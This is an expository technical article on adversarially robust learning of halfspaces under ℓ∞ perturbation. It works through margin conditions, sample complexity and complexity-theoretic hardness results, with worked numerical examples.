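# Robust loss under ℓ∞ perturbation and how much harder it is to learn than agnostic classification

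## Learning from labelled examples, and what it means for learning to be hard

A classifier is a rule that assigns one of two labels to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to a message. Machine learning produces such rules from labelled examples. Adversarially robust learning is stricter than ordinary learning because the rule must give the right label to an input and to every slightly altered version of it. The robust loss counts the inputs on which a classifier fails this test. Under ℓ∞ perturbation, each coordinate of the input may change by at most a fixed amount, γ. Since about 2018, learning theorists have been working out how much extra data and computing time robust learning requires. The answer depends heavily on the baseline, which comes from the theory of ordinary learning.

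### Data, loss and the learning guarantee

The theory starts from a probability distribution over labelled points. A point x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of a scan, and its label y is +1 or −1. The distribution determines how often each pair (x, y) occurs. The learner does not know the distribution. It receives n independent draws from it and must output a classifier that does well on further draws.

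The 0-1 loss of a classifier on a labelled point is 1 if the classifier labels the point wrongly and 0 otherwise. Its average over the distribution is the standard error, which is the probability of misclassifying a fresh example. Unlike the robust loss, the 0-1 loss ignores how close a point is to the decision boundary, so a point barely on the correct side still has loss 0.

No learner can do well against every conceivable labelling rule, so the theory fixes a class of classifiers as a benchmark. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of all neural networks with a prescribed architecture. OPT_0 is the smallest standard error that any member of the class achieves. The learner succeeds if, whatever the distribution, its output has standard error at most OPT_0 + ε with probability at least 1 − τ.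 The excess error we accept is ε, and τ is the chance we accept that an unrepresentative sample makes the learner fail. Learning with this guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning.

The tolerance τ is much easier to reduce than ε. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) sets τ to 1/3, since anyone who wants a smaller value can run the learner several times on fresh data and keep the output that tests best. The probability that ten runs all fail is (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000.

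### Halfspaces, clean data and noisy data

A halfspace is a classifier that labels x as +1 if the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is zero or more, and as −1 if it is negative. For example, with two coordinates and the weights w = (0.6, −0.4), the point (0.5, 0.2) has the sum 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22 and gets the label +1. The point (0.2, 0.5) has the sum 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08 and gets −1, but moving each coordinate by 0.1, to (0.3, 0.4), flips the label. The boundary is the line 0.6x₁ = 0.4x₂. In d coordinates it is a flat surface through the origin, and adding a coordinate that always equals 1 allows boundaries that don't pass through the origin. Halfspaces are among the simplest classifiers, and researchers have studied how to learn them since the Perceptron algorithm of 1958.

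Learning is realizable when some classifier in the class has zero error. In agnostic learning, the learner cannot assume such a classifier exists and must do nearly as well as the best one in the class, even if its error is high. David Haussler, and Michael Kearns with colleagues, introduced the agnostic model in the early 1990s.

Realizability can fail because of noise. If two radiologists give the same scan different labels, no rule can match both. It can also fail when the labels are consistent but the class is too limited to fit them. Suppose (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.2) both carry the label −1. For any choice of weights, the two weighted sums are negatives of each other, so they cannot both be below zero, and every halfspace gets at least one of the points wrong. The agnostic model covers both kinds of failure, including errors that fall in the most misleading places possible. Some milder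 models lie between the realizable and agnostic models, such as one in which a halfspace generates the labels and each label is then flipped at random with some fixed probability.

A proper learner must output a classifier from the class it competes with, while an improper learner may output any classifier. For example, a majority vote of three halfspaces is generally not a halfspace, so only an improper learner could return it when competing with the class of halfspaces.

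This freedom can greatly reduce running time. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed in 1988 that, under a standard assumption, proper learning is intractable for logical formulas that join three AND-terms by OR. But each such formula can also be written as an AND of three-variable ORs, and a simple, fast algorithm learns that larger class. A proof that proper learners must be slow therefore does not rule out a fast improper one, so it matters which kind of learner a hardness theorem covers.

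### How many examples learning takes

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in d coordinates it equals d. It is at least d because halfspaces can produce all 2^d labellings of the d points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The weighted sum at the i-th point is wᵢ, so the sign of each weight sets the label of one point. The dimension is at most d because any d + 1 points are linearly dependent, which rules out at least one labelling.

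Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the optimal sample sizes, up to constant factors:

- realizable: (VC + log(1/τ)) / ε
- agnostic: (VC + log(1/τ)) / ε²

For halfspaces in 100 coordinates and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and τ, that is 10,000 examples against a million.

The square arises because learning from noisy data requires comparing error rates. On clean data, a single mistake rules out a classifier. A classifier with error above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is tiny once n is several times 1/ε. On noisy data, every classifier makes mistakes, so the learner has to distinguish an error of, say, 0.30 from one of 0.31. Observed error rates over n examples fluctuate by roughly 1/√n, so a gap of ε is only detectable once n is around 1/ε².

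Between the two regimes there is a smooth passage, and its exact shape was settled only in August 2026. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner, generally an improper one, whose standard error is with probability 1 − τ at most

OPT_0 + C · ( √( OPT_0 · (VC + log(1/τ)) / n ) + (VC + log(1/τ)) / n ).

The square-root term disappears when OPT_0 is zero, leaving the realizable rate, and dominates when OPT_0 is a constant such as 0.2, giving the agnostic rate. A sample of order VC/ε is still enough when OPT_0 is positive but no larger than ε. A matching lower bound, which also holds for improper learners, means that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all classes of a given VC dimension. The constant C in the theorem is 7·10⁸, so these bounds describe how sample sizes grow but are no use for planning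 an experiment.

A mismatch between the class and the true labels is enough to produce the 1/ε², even when the labels aren't random. Ben-David and colleagues recount a 2014 theorem of Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner for the case in which every point has one fixed label. If members of the class can disagree on arbitrarily many points, as halfspaces can, the learner still needs on the order of log(1/τ)/ε² examples.

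### Few examples, slow algorithms

So far this section has covered how much data learning needs, not how much computing time. The simplest way to learn with the agnostic sample size is empirical risk minimization, which picks the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. For halfspaces on clean data this is easy. Each example gives a linear inequality in the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all in time polynomial in n and d.

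If some labels are wrong, the learner must instead find the weights that violate the fewest inequalities, without knowing in advance which ones to give up. The difficulty is computational. By the rough count above, a million examples in 100 coordinates are plenty for ε = 0.01, but halfspaces can typically split such a sample in more than 10^400 ways, and no known method avoids exponential work in the worst case.

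Complexity theory can rarely prove that no method exists, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows one. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says that theorists lack the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds and so rely on hardness assumptions. A typical hardness theorem for learning shows that a fast learner would yield a fast algorithm for some other problem that most people believe has none. The conclusion that no fast learner exists therefore depends on that belief.

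The best-known assumption is P ≠ NP. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is trivial, but nobody knows a way to find one significantly faster than trying all the groups. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Minimizing a halfspace's mistakes on a noisy sample is one such problem. P versus NP remains open as of December 2026.

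The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a sharper conjecture, about a problem called 3-SAT. An instance consists of n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or their negations, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Exhaustive search takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a 1985 algorithm that reduces the base from 2 to about 1.62, but its running time is still exponential. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn).

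ETH is false, as OpenAI and then Anthropic proved in papers published in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), up to a polynomial factor. The saving is slight at any realistic size. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97n. The algorithm nevertheless refutes ETH, which was a claim about growth in the limit.

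The October result refutes both ETH and Gap-ETH, a stronger conjecture. Gap-ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm running in time 2^o(n), even a randomized one, can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT instances from those in which every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. It fails along with ETH because an algorithm that decides satisfiability also distinguishes these two cases. A proof that Gap-ETH implies a running-time lower bound for some problem is still valid, but its premise is now false, so it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard. The refutation does not by itself give a faster algorithm for that problem.

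Another kind of assumption comes from cryptography, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Such assumptions suit learning theory because a learner also works from random draws, and if the labels encode a cryptographic secret, even an improper learner that predicted them would break the scheme. The refutation of ETH rules out some of these assumptions. *From Gap-ETH to FPT-Inapproximability* (2017) reports a theorem of Benny Applebaum that Gap-ETH holds if there are one-way functions that are exponentially hard to invert and whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits. Since refuting ETH also refutes Gap-ETH, no such functions can exist. The refutation does not affect much weaker assumptions, which say only that an attack takes more than polynomial time.

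Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms need no unproved assumption, but they cover fewer algorithms. In this model, which Kearns introduced in 1993, the algorithm submits a bounded function of a labelled point and receives the function's average over the distribution, correct to within a set tolerance. It never receives individual examples. Some tasks provably require either an enormous number of queries or a tiny tolerance. Many standard methods, including most forms of gradient descent, fit the model, so such a bound is good evidence that a task is hard, though it doesn't rule out algorithms outside the model. Gaussian elimination, for example, quickly learns parity functions (whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd sum) from clean examples, although no statistical query algorithm can do so efficiently.

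### Harder than what?

The claim that robust learning is harder has at least three readings, and each of them can concern examples or running time.

On clean data, the comparison is between robust and ordinary learning when a perfect classifier exists. For the robust learner, "perfect" means zero robust error. Ordinary learning of halfspaces is easy in this setting, in both the number of examples and the running time, so if the robust version were slow, robustness would be the cause.

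On noisy data, robust learning should be compared with ordinary agnostic learning, which is already computationally hard for halfspaces. A theorem that robust agnostic learning is slow may therefore not show that robustness adds any difficulty. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite earlier work finding that robust agnostic learning of halfspaces needs essentially the same number of examples as ordinary agnostic learning.

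We can also compare robust learning under ℓ∞ perturbation with robust learning under Euclidean perturbation, which moves a point a straight-line distance of at most γ. For a fixed approximation quality, the 2020 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues takes time 2^O(1/γ²) · poly(d/ε) in the Euclidean case and d^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε) in the ℓ∞ case. Both are polynomial in d when γ is fixed, but the degree in the ℓ∞ case grows as γ shrinks. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove, assuming Gap-ETH, that proper learners cannot avoid this growth.

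## The robust loss and why it is a margin condition for halfspaces

Robust loss depends on which changes to a point count as small. The perturbation set U(x) contains every point that an adversary may put in place of x, including x itself. Under ℓ∞ perturbation of radius γ, U(x) contains all points z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ γ in every coordinate, which form a cube centred on x with sides of length 2γ. For an image with pixel values between −1 and 1, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary brighten some pixels and darken others at the same time, each by up to 0.1. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, describe the choice of U as a belief that every point in U(x) has the same label as x. A different choice of U could reflect the belief that changing a handful of pixels by any amount does not change the label.

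The robust loss of a classifier h on a labelled point (x, y) is 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 if h gives the label y throughout U(x). Its average over the distribution is the robust error:

Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

The learner still trains on unaltered examples, and the adversary alters only the test points. The definition requires only that a bad z exists, even if nobody could find it in reasonable time, as Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

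### Misclassification and closeness to the boundary

A classifier h incurs robust loss on an example (x, y) exactly when it mislabels x or its prediction changes somewhere in the perturbation set U(x). If h(x) ≠ y, then h mislabels a point of U(x), namely x. If the prediction changes within U(x), then h assigns both labels there, and one of them differs from y. If neither happens, h gives every point of U(x) the label h(x) = y, and the loss is 0.

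Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the robust error as exactly the standard error plus a boundary error. The boundary error is the probability that h labels x correctly but gives the other label somewhere in U(x). Their training method, TRADES, is based on this split and has a parameter that sets the balance between the two terms.

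Other work measures closeness to the boundary without using the label y. Ashtiani and colleagues call this the margin loss, and *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) calls its average under Euclidean perturbations the boundary volume. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate this average, but adding it to the standard error gives only an upper bound on the robust error, because points that are both mislabelled and close to the boundary count twice. If a classifier mislabels 5% of points, 8% lie within the perturbation radius of its boundary, and 2% are in both groups, the robust error is 5 + 8 − 2 = 11%, while the sum is 13%.

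The robust error is therefore never below the standard error. The two are equal at γ = 0, and the robust error does not decrease as γ grows.

### The worst shift for a halfspace

For most classifiers, "the label changes somewhere in U(x)" is a statement about infinitely many points. For a halfspace it reduces to one inequality.

Suppose the adversary replaces x by x + t, where every |tᵢ| is at most γ. The weighted sum changes by w₁t₁ + … + w_d t_d. Each term involves only one coordinate of t, so the adversary can choose the coordinates separately. If the label is +1, the adversary lowers the sum as far as possible by taking tᵢ = −γ where wᵢ is positive and tᵢ = +γ where wᵢ is negative. Each term then equals −γ|wᵢ|, so the sum falls by γ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d| is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If the label is −1, the adversary reverses every shift and raises the sum by the same amount.

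Both cases fit in one formula if we define the score of a labelled point as y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the halfspace is right and negative when it is wrong:

lowest score over U(x) = y⟨w, x⟩ − γ‖w‖₁.

The robust loss is 0 if the original score is above γ‖w‖₁ and 1 if it is below. If the two are equal, the worst shift moves the point onto the boundary, where the halfspace assigns +1, so the loss is 0 for a positive point and 1 for a negative point.

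Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the classifier unchanged but makes every score ten times larger, so the size of a score has no meaning until we fix the scale of w. With ‖w‖₁ = 1, a point has zero robust loss exactly when its score is at least γ, up to the tie rule. The γ-margin error is the share of points that fail this condition, which are those where the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ − yγ differs from y.

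Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in Fact 1 that, for every non-zero w and every distribution, the robust error of the halfspace equals the γ-margin error of w after scaling. (For points labelled −1, the printed proof subtracts γ from the weighted sum where the definition adds it, but the slip is harmless.) OPT_γ is therefore both the smallest γ-margin error and the smallest robust error of any halfspace. Learning theorists had studied margins long before adversarial examples drew attention, and Fact 1 lets their methods carry over to robust learning of halfspaces without loss.

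The same argument works for other norms. If the adversary may use any shift whose ℓp norm is at most γ, then by Hölder's inequality the weighted sum can change by at most γ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some shift achieves this bound. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. The worst Euclidean shift points along w, so it moves the coordinates with large weights the most. The worst ℓ∞ shift moves every coordinate by the full γ, however small its weight, so many small weights can add up to a large change.

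Duality also gives the distance from a point x to the boundary, which is |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm and |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖₂ in the Euclidean norm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) connects this with gradient-based attacks on neural networks, which treat the network as linear near x and shift each coordinate according to the sign of the gradient.

For example, the weights w = (0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1) have ‖w‖₁ = 1. The point x = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.9), with label +1, has score 0.20 − 0.06 − 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.21.

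| Perturbation | Worst shifted point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.21 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.11 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.25 | (0.25, −0.45, 0.35, 0.65) | −0.04 |
| Euclidean, radius 0.25 | (0.32, −0.34, 0.19, 0.85) | 0.07 |

The point is classified correctly, so its 0-1 loss is 0. Its distance to the boundary is 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, so its robust loss is 0 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and 1 at a radius of 0.25. A Euclidean perturbation of size 0.25 cannot change its predicted label, because the Euclidean distance to the boundary is about 0.38. Since ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55, such a perturbation lowers the score by at most about 0.14.

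### When the two losses prefer different classifiers

A learner that minimizes standard error can have the worst possible robust error. Suppose points have two coordinates and the labels y = ±1 are equally common. The second coordinate is always 0.1y, so it is small but always reveals the label. The first coordinate is y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise, so it is larger but sometimes wrong.

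The halfspace w = (0, 1) uses only the second coordinate and classifies every point correctly, so OPT_0 = 0. But at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, the adversary can move that coordinate from 0.1y to −0.1y on every point, so the robust error is 1. The halfspace w = (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate. It mislabels 10% of points and classifies the other 90% correctly with a score of 1, so its robust error at radius 0.2 is still 0.1.

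No halfspace has robust loss below 0.1, so OPT_0.2 = 0.1. A halfspace with lower loss would have to satisfy the margin condition both on points whose first coordinate is right and on points where it is wrong, which requires w₁ + 0.1w₂ ≥ 0.2 and −w₁ + 0.1w₂ ≥ 0.2. Adding the inequalities gives w₂ ≥ 2, which is impossible when |w₁| + |w₂| = 1.

A richer class of classifiers would not help either. The points (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have labels +1 and −1 and are 0.2 apart, so their perturbation sets overlap at radius 0.2. Whatever label a classifier gives in the overlap, it incurs robust loss on at least one of the two points. The same holds for (−1, −0.1) and (−1, 0.1). The rarer point in each pair has probability 0.05, so every classifier has robust error at least 0.1.

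Whether a distribution is realizable therefore depends on the radius. In this example, OPT_γ is 0 for every γ below 0.1 and jumps to 0.1 just above that radius. So the distribution is realizable for ordinary learning and for robust learning at radius 0.05, but robust learning at radius 0.2 has to be agnostic.

Zhang and colleagues construct a more extreme case on the interval from 0 to 1. They divide it into strips whose width equals the perturbation radius and alternate the labels from strip to strip. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has standard error 0, but its robust error is 1 because an allowed perturbation can move any point into a neighboring strip, where the label is different. A classifier that always predicts +1 has standard and robust error 1/2, and no classifier has a smaller robust error.

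### Equal radii are not equal demands

At the same γ, an ℓ∞ adversary is stronger than a Euclidean one, because the ℓ∞ ball of radius γ is a cube that contains the Euclidean ball of radius γ. The cube's corners are at Euclidean distance γ√d from its centre. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, d is 784, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 allows changes of Euclidean length up to 0.1 × 28 = 2.8.

Theorists partly correct for this by scaling the data to the norm. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that the points lie in the unit ball of the norm that measures the perturbation, so every coordinate is between −1 and 1 for ℓ∞ perturbation, and the vector has Euclidean length at most 1 for Euclidean perturbation. A margin of 0.1 is then a tenth of the largest possible score in either case.

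Even after this correction, the same number makes different demands. Take points with coordinates in [−1, 1] and a halfspace with ‖w‖₁ = 1 that achieves an ℓ∞ margin of γ. To turn this into a Euclidean problem:

1. Divide every point by √d, since its Euclidean length may be as large as √d. All scores shrink by the same factor, and the margin becomes γ/√d.
2. Rescale w to Euclidean length 1. Its length was at most 1, because ‖w‖₂ never exceeds ‖w‖₁, so this step can only increase the margin.

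The conversion guarantees a Euclidean margin of only γ/√d. If w puts all its weight on one coordinate, its length is already 1, so the second step doesn't increase the margin. If w spreads its weight evenly, with 1/d on each coordinate, its length is 1/√d and the second step restores the margin to γ. With 10,000 coordinates and γ = 0.1, the Euclidean margin can be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1.

Substituting γ/√d for γ in the Euclidean running time, 2^O(1/γ²) up to a polynomial factor, gives 2^O(d/γ²), which is exponential in the number of coordinates. A learner for ℓ∞ margins therefore has to use the ℓ1 scaling of the weights directly rather than reduce to the Euclidean case.

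### Checking a single point

We can tell whether a halfspace classifies x robustly without checking all 2^d corners of the cube around x, by computing y⟨w, x⟩ − γ‖w‖₁ in time proportional to d. We can therefore compute a halfspace's robust error on a sample of n points exactly, in time proportional to nd. If learning robust halfspaces is slow, the cause is the search for good weights, since testing a candidate is fast.

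Checking robustness is harder for richer classifiers. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) study classifiers that label x by the sign of a polynomial g. Checking a point then means finding the largest or smallest value of g over the cube. This is usually NP-hard for degree 2 and above, because a polynomial can contain products of coordinates, which make the best shift of one coordinate depend on the shifts of the others. Awasthi and colleagues therefore use an approximate check, which either finds a bad point in a somewhat larger cube or certifies that the original cube contains none. Lange and colleagues note that finding the extremes of a polynomial over a Euclidean ball is also NP-hard in the worst case, so the difficulty is not specific to ℓ∞.

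The check is no easier for neural networks. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are active, the network is linear and the check is a linear program. But n units have up to 2^n patterns of activity, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the verification problem is NP-complete. The networks tested there, from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 hidden units each, which allows more than 10^90 patterns. The solver Reluplex still verified various properties of these networks by delaying case distinctions as long as possible. Verifiers that always reach a definite answer still use similar methods. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), they encode the network as a linear program with yes-or-no variables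 for the units, or search through the cases by branch and bound.

These worst cases do not all depend on rare settings of the weights. The 2026 paper cites a result by Soltanalian on networks whose parameters all receive independent random noise. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, no complete verifier for these networks runs in polynomial time in the smoothed sense, which averages over the noise.

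The problem isn't easy with few inputs either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how hard it is to decide whether a network with a single hidden layer ever produces a positive output. Enumerating the regions on which the network is linear solves this in time about n^d for n hidden units and d inputs. They prove that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d. Under a standard assumption, this means that no algorithm runs in time f(d) times a polynomial whose degree doesn't depend on d, for any computable function f.

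### Comparing with the true rule instead

Some papers use "robust error" for a different quantity. The robust loss compares h(z), the classifier's label at the perturbed point, with y, the label of the original point. If a true rule c labels every input, we could instead compare h(z) with c(z), the correct label at the perturbed point. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues call the first comparison "constant in the ball" and the second "exact in the ball". Diochnos and colleagues describe a third version, which compares h(z) with h(x), the classifier's label at the original point, and uses no correct label.

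The constant and exact versions agree whenever the true rule gives one label throughout U(x), which is the assumption behind the intended choice of U(x). If an allowed perturbation can change the correct label, they may differ completely. Suppose the true rule in the two-coordinate example above is the sign of the second coordinate, everywhere in the plane. The halfspace w = (0, 1) is then the true rule, so its exact-in-the-ball error is 0 at every radius, but its robust error at radius 0.2 is 1.

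Gourdeau and colleagues give a starker example with parity functions on bit strings, where the adversary may flip one bit. Flipping any bit in the relevant subset changes the parity, so even the true parity function has a constant-in-the-ball error of 1. The gap between the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball errors widens with the radius. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) observes that when the perturbation set is the entire space, minimizing the constant-in-the-ball error yields a constant function, whereas minimizing the exact-in-the-ball error yields the true rule.

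The versions can also differ in the opposite direction. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules that output 1 when all the bits in some subset are 1, on uniformly random bit strings. Suppose the learned rule requires 100 particular bits and the true rule only 5. A random string has about 50 zeros among the 100 bits, so the adversary must flip about 50 bits to change the learned rule's answer, which makes it look very robust. But setting at most 5 bits to 1 makes the true answer 1, while the learned rule usually still outputs 0. Under the exact-in-the-ball measure, at most 6 flips are enough on average to cause an error.

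Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version because a perfect classifier should not count as vulnerable. But to evaluate this loss, the learner must know the correct labels of points it never saw. The exact version also makes learning impossible in very simple cases. Gourdeau and colleagues consider data in which the first two bits always agree and the label equals one of them. No sample shows which one, and the standard error is zero either way. But after the adversary flips one of those bits, the two candidate rules disagree. Any classifier the learner outputs has an exact-in-the-ball error of at least 1/2 on average over the two possibilities, however many examples the learner has seen. They extend the argument to show that, without assumptions about the distribution, no nontrivial class of rules on bit strings is learnable from polynomially many examples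 against an adversary who flips a single bit. Trivial classes here are those with at most two members that disagree everywhere.

A more basic reason to use the robust loss in agnostic learning is that the exact-in-the-ball error can be undefined. That error requires a function c that gives the correct label of every point, including perturbed ones, and no such function exists when two radiologists label the same scan differently. The robust loss needs only the classifier and the recorded label y. Diakonikolas and colleagues use it in this setting, and Lange and colleagues still state their guarantees in terms of it in November 2026, though with Euclidean perturbations instead of ℓ∞.

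## Agnostic learning of halfspaces and the Euclidean margin, up to 2019

On noisy data, the baseline for robust learning is ordinary agnostic learning of halfspaces, and no known efficient algorithm does this well. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, reports that the best known efficient algorithms are guaranteed to beat random guessing only when OPT_0, the error of the best halfspace, is at most about (log d)/d. With d = 1,000 coordinates, the best halfspace must therefore classify about 99% of points correctly.

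### Hardness on arbitrary data

The evidence of hardness for proper learners dates from 2006. By Daniely's account, Vitaly Feldman, Parikshit Gopalan, Subhash Khot and Ashok Kumar Ponnuswami proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish samples on which some halfspace has error at most 2^(−√log d) from samples on which every halfspace has error at least 1/2 − 2^(−√log d). With a million coordinates and logarithms to base 2, the two errors are about 4.5% and 45.5%. The result assumes that some problem in NP has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, that is, no algorithm that runs in time 2^((log d)^c) for a constant c.

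Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, in work from the same year whose final version appeared in 2009, assumed only P ≠ NP. They proved that even if some halfspace correctly classifies 99% of a sample, it is NP-hard to find one that correctly classifies 51%. The same holds with any constant below 100% in place of 99% and any constant above 50% in place of 51%.

OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not affect the halfspace results in this section, because none of them, including the theorem of Guruswami and Raghavendra, depends on the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture makes many optimization problems NP-hard even to approximate slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique, allows. The proof does strengthen a related result on classifiers that take the sign of a fixed-degree polynomial. In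 2011 Ilias Diakonikolas, Ryan O'Donnell, Rocco Servedio and Yi Wu assumed the conjecture to show that efficient proper learners cannot beat guessing by any constant for these classifiers, and the problem is now known to be NP-hard without that assumption.

Proving hardness for improper learners requires a different argument, because a typical NP-hardness proof recovers the solution to an NP-hard problem from the weights of the learner's halfspace, and an improper learner may output a hypothesis that has no such weights. Feldman and colleagues also proved a hardness result for improper learners, assuming the security of a cryptosystem, but it ruled out only exact agnostic learning. It did not rule out a learner with error 1.001 times OPT_0.

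Daniely closed most of that gap under an assumption about random parity constraints. Each constraint states whether the sum of K chosen bits, out of N unknown bits, is odd or even. If the constraints are random and numerous, every assignment satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumed that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a list from one in which some assignment satisfies all but a small fraction η. When η = 0, Gaussian elimination can distinguish them efficiently. For constant η, the best algorithms Daniely cites need about N^(K/2) constraints, and the assumption concerns much shorter lists.

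The proof converts the constraints into labelled examples. If the constraints are random, the labels are fair coin flips independent of the points, so no classifier of any form can predict new labels better than chance. If the constraints are nearly satisfiable, some halfspace fits the examples with error at most η. A learner that beat guessing in the second case would therefore distinguish the two kinds of constraint list. Daniely concludes that, for every c > 0, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee error below 1/2 − 1/d^c, even when OPT_0 is an arbitrarily small constant.

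How much to trust this result depends on its assumption. An earlier version of the method, by Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, used a more speculative assumption about constraint problems, which other researchers refuted about a year later. Daniely gives several reasons to believe the replacement, including proofs that large families of algorithms fail on the problem assumed to be hard. A version of the result for statistical query algorithms needs no assumption.

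Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached nearly the same conclusion by assuming that two lattice problems are hard in the worst case, an assumption on which much modern cryptography relies. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. The first problem, gapSVP, is to approximate the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice, and the second, SIVP, is to find a full set of short independent vectors. A learner that beat guessing would yield an algorithm that solves these problems for every lattice.

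In Tiegel's construction, the points look Gaussian in every direction except a secret one. Along the secret direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced slabs, with the slabs of positive points midway between those of negative points. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this arrangement from a plain Gaussian with random labels. Yet a polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring slabs classifies almost every point correctly. This polynomial becomes a halfspace if we treat every product of coordinates, up to the polynomial's degree, as a new coordinate. Because there are so many new coordinates, the proof has to assume that lattice problems resist even subexponential algorithms.

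The refutation of ETH does not affect this assumption. A 2026 result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* concerns the hardness of approximating the closest vector problem, which is a different lattice problem, so it does not settle the assumption either.

Some hardness remains even when the points are exactly Gaussian. An algorithm then reaches error OPT_0 + ε in time d^O(1/ε²), and Tiegel shows that the exponent must grow almost that fast as ε shrinks. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies the same question for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, assuming subexponential hardness of Learning With Errors, a cryptographic problem.

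### Competing only with OPT_γ

The usual remedy is to weaken the benchmark. The learner no longer has to match the best halfspace, only the best halfspace that keeps its distance from most of the data. Scale the points to Euclidean length at most 1 and the weights to length 1. An α-agnostic learner for margin γ outputs a classifier whose standard error is at most

α · OPT_γ + ε.

OPT_γ is never below OPT_0, so this target is easier to meet but less informative. If most points lie close to every good boundary, OPT_γ is near 1/2 and the guarantee is little better than random guessing.

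A margin helps because the learner needs only approximate weights. Projecting the data onto 1/γ² random directions, up to a logarithmic factor, changes almost all scores by less than γ/2, so the original number of coordinates hardly matters. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) cites earlier proofs that log(1/τ)/(ε²γ²) examples are necessary and sufficient, up to constants. Here 1/γ² replaces the VC dimension. At γ = 0.1, the learner needs about as many examples as for ordinary halfspaces in 100 coordinates, even if the data have a million.

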